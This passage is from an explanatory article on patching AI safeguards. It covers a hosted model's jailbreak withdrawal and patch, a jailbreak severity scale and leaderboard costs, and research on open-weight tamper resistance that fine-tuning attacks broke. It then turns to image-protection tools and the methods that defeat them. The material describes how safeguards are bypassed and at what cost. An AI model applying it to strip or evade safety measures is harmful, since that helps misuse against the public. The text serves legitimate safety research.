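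The patch, a new classifier, covered every user as soon as Fable 5 became available again, because the model runs only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control.

The delay was 20 days, counting from Amazon's call to officials, which is slow for a hosted system. Engineering may account for only a little of it, because Anthropic spent the period reviewing the evidence with the government and could not restore access until the controls ended. The model was offline for nearly all of that time, so attackers gained nothing from the delay, but legitimate users lost access for 19 days. Anthropic has not said what the classifier cost to train.

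The withdrawal was also a kind of patch, since it stopped every attack on the model, known or unknown, along with every legitimate use. Regulators or companies can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which gives defenders a fallback when they have no narrower repair ready.

After the repair, Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The system sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, but from a weaker model. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. If that is right, the patch barely changed what an attacker could learn, and its main effect was to restore a restriction that officials had seen someone bypass.

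The breadth of the patch is the hardest part to judge. The 99 percent figure covers the technique in the report, much as Peng's team measured how well a filter stopped variants of a jailbreak it had already seen. The figure doesn't measure how long an attacker who studied the new classifier would need to find another way through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies can generally fix a jailbreak once they hear of it but keep facing new ones.

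### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion in June on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A reviewer scores four things and adds up the results:

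- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn of the technique.

A finding with no capability gain rates CJS-0, and the scoring stops there. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month, before other tools could, would have rated as serious. The same output today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens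 Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

By this rule, Amazon's finding would probably score at or near zero if Anthropic described it correctly, and much higher if the administration did. The scale would have narrowed the dispute, without resolving it, to a question both sides could test: whether the bypass let Fable 5 do something weaker models could not.

Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits something fundamental in the model, so a fix is unlikely soon. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues described, in which models identify the speaker by style instead of by tags, might qualify. An easily patched jailbreak gets no corresponding reduction, which makes sense because the damage may come before the patch.

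Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures in the most severe cases as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Amazon's report reached the White House before the two companies had agreed how to handle it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers in general still have no safe and reliable way to report their findings to AI companies.

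### Whether new attacks are becoming more expensive

If patching works, each new attack should take more effort than the last. The best comparison across companies comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group run by Adam Gleave, who worked on the KataGo attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) automatically combined 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role-play or text encodings. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one field.

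| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound, not the price of an actual break. After 1,000 random trials with no success, a success rate above about 0.3 percent is unlikely. But the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so a 0.3 percent success rate would still mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

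Timm's team used only fixed attacks and left out methods that keep adjusting a prompt based on the target's responses. Those methods work best against the strongest defences but cost too much to run on the whole set. The leaderboard therefore resembles the tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised, although the team describes passing it as a minimum, not proof of security.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either. But according to The Decoder, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem, so nobody outside the company confirmed that the repair worked. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, according to the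 security firm Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report.

Some of AISI's other measurements do show jailbreaks taking longer to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies (2025) said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The gains were also uneven, since jailbreaks took about 5 hours to find for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant than others, so Davies attributes the improvement to work on safeguards.

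Anthropic reports that government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A bug-bounty firm, 0DIN, ran its catalogue of existing jailbreaks on three successive Claude models. On Opus 4.7, 130 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the June withdrawal cut the Fable 5 test short. Part of that fall may only mean that Anthropic had learned to block those particular jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues avoided exact copies of public prompts because they expected that companies had patched those prompts but that the underlying techniques would often still work in a new form.

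Grok is an example of narrow repair. Between versions 4.3 and 4.5, the number of expert-chosen universal jailbreaks for biological weapons fell from ten to zero, but the number in each of the other four fields stayed about the same or grew.

Together, the figures make it likely that new attacks on the best-defended hosted models took considerably more effort to develop in mid-2026 than in early 2025, at least for biological weapons. The evidence for cyberattacks is thinner and less favourable. Both sides are also automating their work. OpenAI says in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that it used over 700,000 graphics-processor hours, about 80 years on one processor, to search for universal jailbreaks. It also says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the weakness and retests. Gleave, who had worked on this kind of problem for a decade, was pessimistic about such defences until recently,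 according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

A strong defence at one company also protects the public less than that company's test results suggest. Anthropic's patches apply to every copy of Fable 5 but not to other companies' models, so an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5, where a universal cyber jailbreak cost an average of $24 to find.

### What a 24-hour patch is worth

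*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to work out how fast a company needs to patch. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer gathers jailbreaks from its own classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme. Every 24 hours it adds them to the training data and updates both the chatbot and the classifiers.

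In a test of this step, someone who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every question before the next update, whereas someone trying to build a weapon has other work to do between questions. Clymer's team assume that the weapon builder benefits from at most three answers a day. To keep the test fair, the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after three successful answers, whichever comes first. Since testers may rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can also edit each one slightly, give the variations to several testers and see how each tester fares.

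The team then convert the result into risk. Without safeguards, a person who can use Q answers a day reaches r answers after r/Q days. With safeguards, the same person also needs time E(r) to get past them, so

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

where p is the chance that the project succeeds after a given amount of time. The safeguards don't change what the person can eventually do. They make it take longer, and some people give up first.

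Suppose the project needs 60 answers and the attacker gets three a day, so it takes 20 days. Suppose also that finding a jailbreak takes seven hours, as in the better case Davies described. If each jailbreak lasts one day, the attacker needs 20 of them.

| Time until each patch | Search for each later jailbreak | Total search time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 hours | 140 hours |
| 1 day | 30 minutes | 16.5 hours |
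| 20 days | none needed | 7 hours |

At seven hours a day, the searching in the first row adds 20 days and doubles the length of the project, so someone willing to spend only a month would give up. In the second row, the patches arrive just as quickly but are so narrow that a small change to the old jailbreak gets past them, and the project takes little more than 22 days. The third row uses the delay from the Fable 5 case. If the model had stayed online during that delay, a single jailbreak would have lasted the whole project.

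The benefit of fast patching also depends on whether the developer learns of the jailbreak. An attacker who keeps quiet and avoids detection by the classifiers could use the same jailbreak for weeks, which is why Clymer's imaginary developer pays for reports and even buys jailbreaks on black markets.

The safety case also allows for patches that fail. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In the team's simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough. The team stresses that the numbers are illustrative and the model's inputs are highly uncertain.

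The three-month margin exists because the imagined attacker needs weeks or months of work. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that take only a few requests, which even an update the next day would come too late to prevent. Some cyberattacks may be like this. If a jailbroken model writes a working exploit for a serious flaw, the attacker can keep using the exploit after the developer patches the model, until someone fixes the targeted software.

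## Open-weight models: safeguards that cannot be updated after release

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours and bring it back with a new classifier because every copy ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up both options. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) write in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers cannot "unrelease" such a model. The company can publish a corrected version, but a safeguard that fails stays broken in the copies people already have.

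Outside filters don't help either, because whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) finds that developers have few ways to defend an open-weight model, while attackers have many ways to compromise it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add in *TamperBench* that defences which act during or after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) require control over that process. A company has this control when customers fine-tune on its servers, but not when they fine-tune a downloaded copy. The developer therefore has to build in all the protection before release, while attackers can study the model for years and use methods that didn't exist when it was released.

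### Why editing weights makes an attacker stronger

Let A be the set of attacks that use only prompts, and B the set that use prompts, weight changes or both. Since a weight editor can also write prompts, B contains all of A, and

max over b in B of harm(b) ≥ max over a in A of harm(a).

A safeguard can therefore never hold up better against the best attack by a weight editor than against the best attack by a prompt writer. The inequality allows the two to be equal, but in practice they are far apart. Tamirisa's team point out that ordinary refusal training gives substantial protection against jailbreaks but breaks down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. (In each step, the training program updates the parameters once, using a small batch of examples.)

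Rando and colleagues note that these attackers also don't need to preserve the model's other abilities, as long as it gives them the harmful information they want. The larger set of attacks makes testing harder, because a tester has to search over the parameters, which often outnumber the values in an input by a factor of a thousand, and choose many more settings for the attack. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of security than it would be for an image classifier.

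No safeguard can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could train a new model without any safeguards. Every claim of tamper resistance therefore needs a limit on the attacker's resources. Tamirisa's team assume an attacker who might fine-tune for 500 steps but won't use a large fraction of the computing that went into the original model.

### Training against simulated tampering

Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), came out in August 2024. It extends adversarial training from altered images to changes in the model's own parameters. In the main experiments, the team tried to keep knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons out of reach in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The training works as follows:

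1. The developer adds an ordinary safeguard, which pushes the model's internal signals for text on the dangerous subject towards random values.
2. In an inner loop, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. In an outer loop, it measures how well the attacked copy handles that text and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less. It also trains the original on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.
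4. It discards the attacked copy and starts again from the adjusted model.

The team ran the outer loop 750 times, for a total of about 48,000 simulated attack steps. In symbols, the developer looks for parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of λ_TR · E_(attack~A) [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

A is the set of simulated attacks, and attack(θ) gives the parameters after one of them. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe, and E averages it over the attacks. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still does well on ordinary text and its internal signals on that text have changed little. The two λ values set the balance between safety and usefulness. For biosecurity, the team gave the safety term four times the weight of the usefulness term.

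The team treat each attack as a fixed shift in the parameters, because working out exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of 64 further training steps would take far too much computing. They calculate which change would make the attacked copy safer and apply it to the original.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method trained the model to maximize the attacker's training loss. When Tamirisa's team tried this, the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss then quickly fell again. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words. With this change, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step of the inner loop.

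The team then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, varying the data, optimiser, length and other settings. They measured the results with WMDP, a set of four-choice questions that covers expert knowledge close to weapons work without asking for anything directly dangerous. Random guessing scores 25 percent.

| Subject | WMDP score with no safeguard | After attacks, best earlier method | After attacks, TAR | General knowledge score, without and with TAR |
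|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

TAR clearly outperformed earlier methods under these attacks, but it lowered general knowledge scores by more than 10 points on average. A version meant to preserve refusals worked less well. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against it 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the ordinary model.

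The team could also patch the method during development. One two-stage attack had raised the biosecurity score to 58.7 percent. After the team added a short version of that attack to the simulated attacks, the full-length version reached only 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. The patch was therefore fairly broad, but developers can make such patches only for attacks discovered before release.

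### How the durability claims failed

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. About four months later, on 10 December 2024, a team from Princeton and Google posted *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. The team used only fine-tuning attacks, which the defenders had said both methods could withstand. They tested the defenders' published models and, in some tests, used the defenders' own code.

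| Change to the test | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise: shuffle the attacker's training examples | Over 90% of harmful questions refused | At two of three learning rates, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the unprotected model |
| TAR: repeat three attacks with new random seeds | WMDP score near 25% for two attacks and about 45% for the third | Over 60% in the best of five runs, for all three attacks |
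| TAR, first version: ask the questions in the model's chat format | About 25%, with no attack | Over 45%, with no attack |

The random seed determines the order of the training examples, among other things. A real attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result, so a defence that works for most seeds may give little protection.

Averaging hid another weakness. The original TAR paper reported the mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Two of the 28 used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of added parameters, and the original results showed that at least one of these largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks reach 30 percent and two reach 65 percent, the mean is only 32.5 percent, but an attacker who knows the results would use one of the two stronger attacks.

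Qi's team also looked at how TAR worked. When they fine-tuned the protected model, the loss jumped sharply in the first few steps, and they suspect the resulting large updates spoiled the rest of the attack. An attack that avoided this early disruption recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. Tamirisa's team had chosen their entropy loss partly to avoid a defence that worked only at the start of an attack, but they seem not to have fully succeeded.

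TAR and RepNoise did not remove the knowledge they were supposed to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended models on harmless data, much of the unwanted ability came back. That data could not have taught the models anything dangerous, so the defences had evidently made the knowledge harder to use but left it in the parameters.

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this. They found that a software library had replaced their random seeds with a default value, so their tests had covered only data orderings already used in training. After correcting the error, they claimed consistent protection for 500 steps and reported that results varied at 1,000. They also found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained dangerous material, which explained the weakness to chat-format questions.

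The defenders removed the material, retrained the model and published a second version. At their request, Qi's team reported most of its results on that version. It no longer had the chat-format weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Copies of the first version still had the weakness.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

If safeguards added at the end of training only hide knowledge, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

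They filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list, and about 92 percent passed without further checks. A small language model then checked whether the rest were about the dangerous subjects. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, or about 8 percent of the initial training set. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

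The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. O'Brien's team reported that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, though the same fine-tuning quickly defeated Circuit Breakers, one of the jailbreak defences that Nasr's team had broken. Filtering held up in the kind of test that TAR and RepNoise had failed.

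Filtered models can still reason about information they never learned if an attacker supplies the missing text or connects the model to a search tool. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. However, it could still help an attacker who can find the text but not understand it.

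Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it much worse at using dangerous information supplied in a prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. This attack, which changed both the weights and the prompt, is an example of why set B is larger than set A.

Filtering training data probably works only for specialised knowledge. Earlier studies filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien's team suggest that toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that need no precise facts, so a model can pick them up from almost any text. They also tried to improve on filtering by training on deliberately false biology, but found no convincing improvement.

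The experiments used small models, multiple-choice questions and a single subject. Filtering also cannot repair an existing model. If a developer discovers after training that the filter missed something important, removing it by filtering means retraining from scratch.

### New defences and attacks in 2026

Tom Tseng and Kellin Pelrine, who had attacked successive versions of KataGo, helped build *TamperBench*, a common test for open-weight models. They and their colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general ability. This rule excluded tampered models that agreed to harmful requests but had lost so much ability that they would have been of little use.

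At least one attack worked well on each of the 21 models, scoring above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of how fully a model complies with harmful requests. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR. The test measured whether models still refused harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether filtering keeps knowledge out.

A defence from June 2026, PATCHER, tries to fix one weakness of TAR. TAR simulates short attacks because it has to run a new one for every update to the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how PATCHER runs a longer attack, records the total change δ that it made to the parameters, and reuses that change for many updates. Its loss is

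L_def = α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L measures how far the model's answers depart from safe ones, and α sets how much weight the attacked version gets. If a 500-step attack serves for 50 defence updates, each update needs only 10 attack steps on average instead of 500. The reuse works because θ moves only a little during those updates, so the old δ is still close to what a new attack would produce.

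In tests by PATCHER's designers on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack success rate after one kind of fine-tuning was 18 percent with PATCHER and 56 percent with ordinary safety training. With different attack data, PATCHER lowered the rate only from 76 to 71 percent. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training throughout, with rates above 90 percent on the same benchmark. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TAR, because it measured refusals and TAR's stronger results had been for restricting knowledge.

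Other researchers have questioned whether fine-tuning is the right attack to defend against. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against two well-known techniques that need few resources and involve no fine-tuning. The techniques raised attack success rates from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

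### Overclaiming without patches

The patchability hypothesis predicts that in a setting like this, whether defences work will become clear early, but false security was still common. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, designers of tampering defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted several hundred. As with image classifiers, new defences kept appearing, with dozens proposed within a few years, and designers mostly tested their own work.

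Outsiders retested TAR within about four months, and its designers lowered their claim from 5,000 steps to 500. Published weights helped speed up the retest, because Qi's team could attack the same file the defenders had used, which outsiders often can't do with a hosted model.

But Qi's team had other advantages. It included Nicholas Carlini, and its paper cites the failures of image-classifier defences as a warning. The defences the team tested also had to withstand an unusually powerful attacker. Either advantage could have let it reach a verdict quickly even if TAR's designers had been able to update every copy.

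Researchers also began to compare how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to remove a model's safeguards. This is more useful than asking whether a model is secure, since nobody can make one secure against unlimited fine-tuning.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning withstood |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | A handful of steps |
| TAR, original claim | Up to 5,000 steps |
| TAR, revised claim | About 500 steps |
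| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |

Steps are a poor unit for this comparison because they vary in size. O'Brien's team used 16 examples per step, while some of the attacks on TAR used 64, so 10,000 of the smaller steps contain five times as many examples as 500 of the larger ones, not 20 times as many. The attacks also used different data, and the teams judged success differently. *TamperTest* proposes a single score based on a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, which would show whether a safeguard fails gradually or all at once.

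### Whether raising the cost is worthwhile

Defenders respond to these breaks by arguing that a safeguard can be useful without being unbreakable. Qi and colleagues compare safeguards to safes, which testers certify to resist a stated set of tools for a fixed period. One common rating means that an expert with ordinary burglary tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that a safeguard might be useful for preventing people from removing protections by accident. They object to claims that don't state these limits.

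The computing cost is still very low. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, at a cost of roughly $200 according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Attacking a trillion-parameter model would cost about $29,000 if it took the same number of steps and the cost per step grew in proportion to the model's size. Nobody knows whether the number of steps would stay the same because, according to the essay, no one has rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes with scale.

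O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power is a weak barrier, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they are fairly harmless. Someone who wanted to teach a filtered model real weapons knowledge might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and find experts willing to help. The team has not measured how good the data would need to be.

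This argument is stronger for filtering than for TAR. If the knowledge is still in the model, an attacker only has to train it enough to bring the knowledge out, and training on harmless text may do that. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to find it elsewhere, and an attacker who has found it needs the model less.

Two things reduce the benefit of making safeguards harder to remove. Attackers can choose the least protected model, as they can with hosted models. And a single attacker who succeeds can post the altered model online, so that nobody else has to remove the safeguards themselves. Protection therefore depends on how much effort removal takes the most capable person willing to share the result, which may be far less than an ordinary user would need.

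Even so, a delay could be valuable if it gives governments or other developers time to prepare for what the model can do. Tamirisa's team present tamper resistance as a supplement to such wider efforts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for more investment in safeguards built into the weights and into how developers distribute them, but acknowledges that current ones are unreliable. For now, developers have good reason to test what a model can do with its safeguards removed before deciding whether to publish it. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were doing this thoroughly.

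## Glaze, Fawkes and other tools that protect published images

People who post photos online, like developers who publish a model's weights, have to add any protection before they publish. Several free tools alter a picture slightly so that a model trained on it learns something false. This is technically data poisoning, but the aim is to protect the picture's owner, not to harm the model's users.

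Tools that protect published images reverse the usual roles. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues call the person protecting a photo the attacker and the company training a model on it the defender, though they note that the company is the one invading someone's privacy. The company also moves second, since it has the altered picture, and often the tool that altered it, before it decides how to train.

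### How the tools alter pictures

The face-recognition systems that Radiya-Dixit's team studied use a network g, called a feature extractor, to turn each photo into a list of numbers. Photos of the same person should get similar lists. To name the person in a new photo x, the system searches its labelled photos for the x′ with the smallest distance

||g(x) − g(x′)||

and returns the name attached to it.

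Academic researchers released Fawkes in July 2020 and LowKey in January 2021 to spoil the labelled photos. Both tools make small, hard-to-see changes to each photo so that a face recognition network turns it into a different list of numbers than it would for an unaltered photo of the same person. When a security camera later takes an ordinary picture of the person, the labelled photo with the closest numbers should belong to someone else. Users can't know which network a company will choose, so the tools compute the changes against known networks, in the hope that they will fool others too. Fawkes' designers promised "strong protection" against unauthorised models, and people had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021.

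Glaze, which a group at the University of Chicago released in March 2023, protects an artist's style. Anyone can fine-tune an image generator on one artist's work to produce new pictures in the same style, which the group calls style mimicry. Glaze's website gives the example of a glazed charcoal portrait, which looks unchanged to people but which a model treats as an abstract painting in Jackson Pollock's style. A generator fine-tuned on such pictures learns the wrong style. The designers reported success rates above 92 percent in ordinary conditions and above 85 percent against adaptive countermeasures.

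Nightshade, from the same group, targets companies that scrape pictures to train a whole image generator. It makes the generator associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts. The group hoped this risk would discourage companies from using pictures without permission. People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times by 2025, according to the project page for LightShed, an attack on both tools.

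### One alteration against every later model

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no tool of this kind can protect people from face recognition. A company can regularly scrape a user's photos and keep them until someone publishes a training method that their alterations do not fool. It can then train on the photos it already has and ignore later ones, which might carry stronger alterations. It loses little, because a system trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

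The argument can be put more formally. Let M_t be the set of models and training methods available at time t, and suppose the user has posted n batches of photos. The user is fully protected at time t only if

batch i fools m, for every i ≤ n and every m in M_t.

Since M_t only grows, users who lose this protection can never regain it. Posting new photos with an improved tool adds batch n + 1, which creates another condition to meet and removes none of the old ones. Radiya-Dixit's team conclude that there is no arms race to win, because nothing the user does later can affect the old photos.

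By contrast, someone who changes their appearance in front of a camera to confuse a finished face-recognition system acts after the company and has the advantage.

A tool could add a secret random element for each user, so that a company that studied the tool and learned to resist one user's alterations might still fail on another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues called designing such a tool an open problem, and noted that it would still fail against a company that waited for better models.

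### A company that adapts and a company that waits

The team tested both strategies on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity played the user and altered every photo available for training. The team then measured how often the system misidentified ordinary photos of that person, and averaged the results over 20 people. Against an older network called WebFace, with no countermeasure, the tools produced error rates of 55 to 77 percent, compared with 8 percent for people who had altered nothing.

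The adaptive company runs the public tools on photos of other people, then retrains WebFace to produce similar numbers for the altered and unaltered versions of each photo. After retraining, the error rate for people who had used a tool was no higher than for the average person. This is easier than adversarial training because an alteration in a published photo stays the same however often the company retrains.

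A company can also train a detector to spot altered photos. Radiya-Dixit's team trained one on photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8 percent of the altered photos, and 99.8 percent of the photos it flagged were altered. A company could then discard the altered photos and keep any clean ones. The team adds that the police might take an interest in people whom a detector exposes as trying to hide.

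To simulate a company that simply waits, they ran the tools against networks whose developers had made no attempt to resist them.

| Tool | Released | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, the network it targeted | Every other network tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Celeb1M, the network it targeted (100% errors), and several older ones | MagFace (March 2021) and an adapted version of CLIP |
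| LowKey | January 2021 | All the standard face-recognition networks, including MagFace | An adapted version of CLIP (January 2021) |

CLIP is a general-purpose image model from OpenAI. The team knew of no face-recognition system built on it, so they fine-tuned it on faces to test the tools against a new kind of network.

Several of the networks that resisted the first version of Fawkes were older than Fawkes, so a company using one of them would not have needed to wait. The update failed against a network released a month earlier. Weak testing partly explains both failures, and Fawkes's designers could have found the first one before release by trying more networks.

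The team also tested whether an update could protect earlier users. They altered half of a person's photos with Fawkes 0.3 and half with Fawkes 1.0, then tested them against Celeb1M. The error rate was 6 percent, compared with 100 percent when all the photos were altered with version 1.0. The system looks for the single closest match, so it needs only some photos that still resemble the person, and the ones altered with version 0.3 did. For the same reason, posting one unaltered photo can greatly weaken the protection of all the others.

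Companies might hesitate to adopt a more robust network if it were less accurate for everyone else. The adapted CLIP was slightly less accurate than the best networks on ordinary photos. But the team matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy by running MagFace first and the adapted CLIP only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened with fewer than 2 percent of ordinary photos.

These experiments made some things easier for the company than in practice, since the photos were tidy and only one person at a time used a tool. They also helped the user, who had no unaltered photos online. Most people do have such photos online, and a company could use only those posted before the first of these tools came out. Even a perfect tool would not protect someone whose face is in those older photos.

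### Simple countermeasures against Glaze

The makers of Glaze knew of this argument before artists came to rely on their tool. They cite it on their website and warn that Glaze is "not a permanent solution". On the same page, they assure artists that nobody can defeat Glaze by taking a screenshot of the picture, cropping, compressing or smoothing it, or adding noise.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, which appeared in June 2024 and was published at ICLR in 2025, Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against low-effort methods that used ordinary software. After a user study of the resulting imitations, they concluded that copyists could easily bypass every existing tool and that the tools gave artists a false sense of security.

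In one of the methods, noisy upscaling, the copyist adds a large amount of random noise to the picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a program that enlarges images and fills in missing detail. The upscaler replaces many of the original pixels with estimates, which removes much of the protective alteration.

The Glaze team confirmed in its published reply that the method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that the method also destroys part of the artwork, so a copyist who removes more of the protection has less of the style left to imitate. They said the damage is worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast work, and smaller for pictures with flat colours and smooth surfaces, so cartoons and anime are more exposed.

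This trade-off gives artists some protection that Fawkes users lack, since a face-recognition company can train its network to cope with altered photos without cleaning them. It is less clear how much protection artists get. The Glaze team first measured the damage with their own version of the upscaler. When Hönig's team shared the original code, the Glaze team acknowledged that it produced better pictures, so their first tests had probably made the attack look weaker than it was.

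Glaze's developers released version 2.1 on the day of their reply, with what they called short-term tweaks to make version 2.0 more resistant to noisy upscaling. For anyone about to post a picture, this was as fast as a patch to a hosted chatbot. Artists could also replace the pictures they had already posted, but not the copies that other people had saved.

### LightShed and later attacks

The group keeps Glaze's source code private to make adaptive attacks harder. But an attacker doesn't need the code to study what the program does to pictures. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran the protection tools on pictures of their own and trained a network to recognise the alterations. Given a new picture x, the network estimates the alteration δ̂ and subtracts it:

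x_clean = x − δ̂

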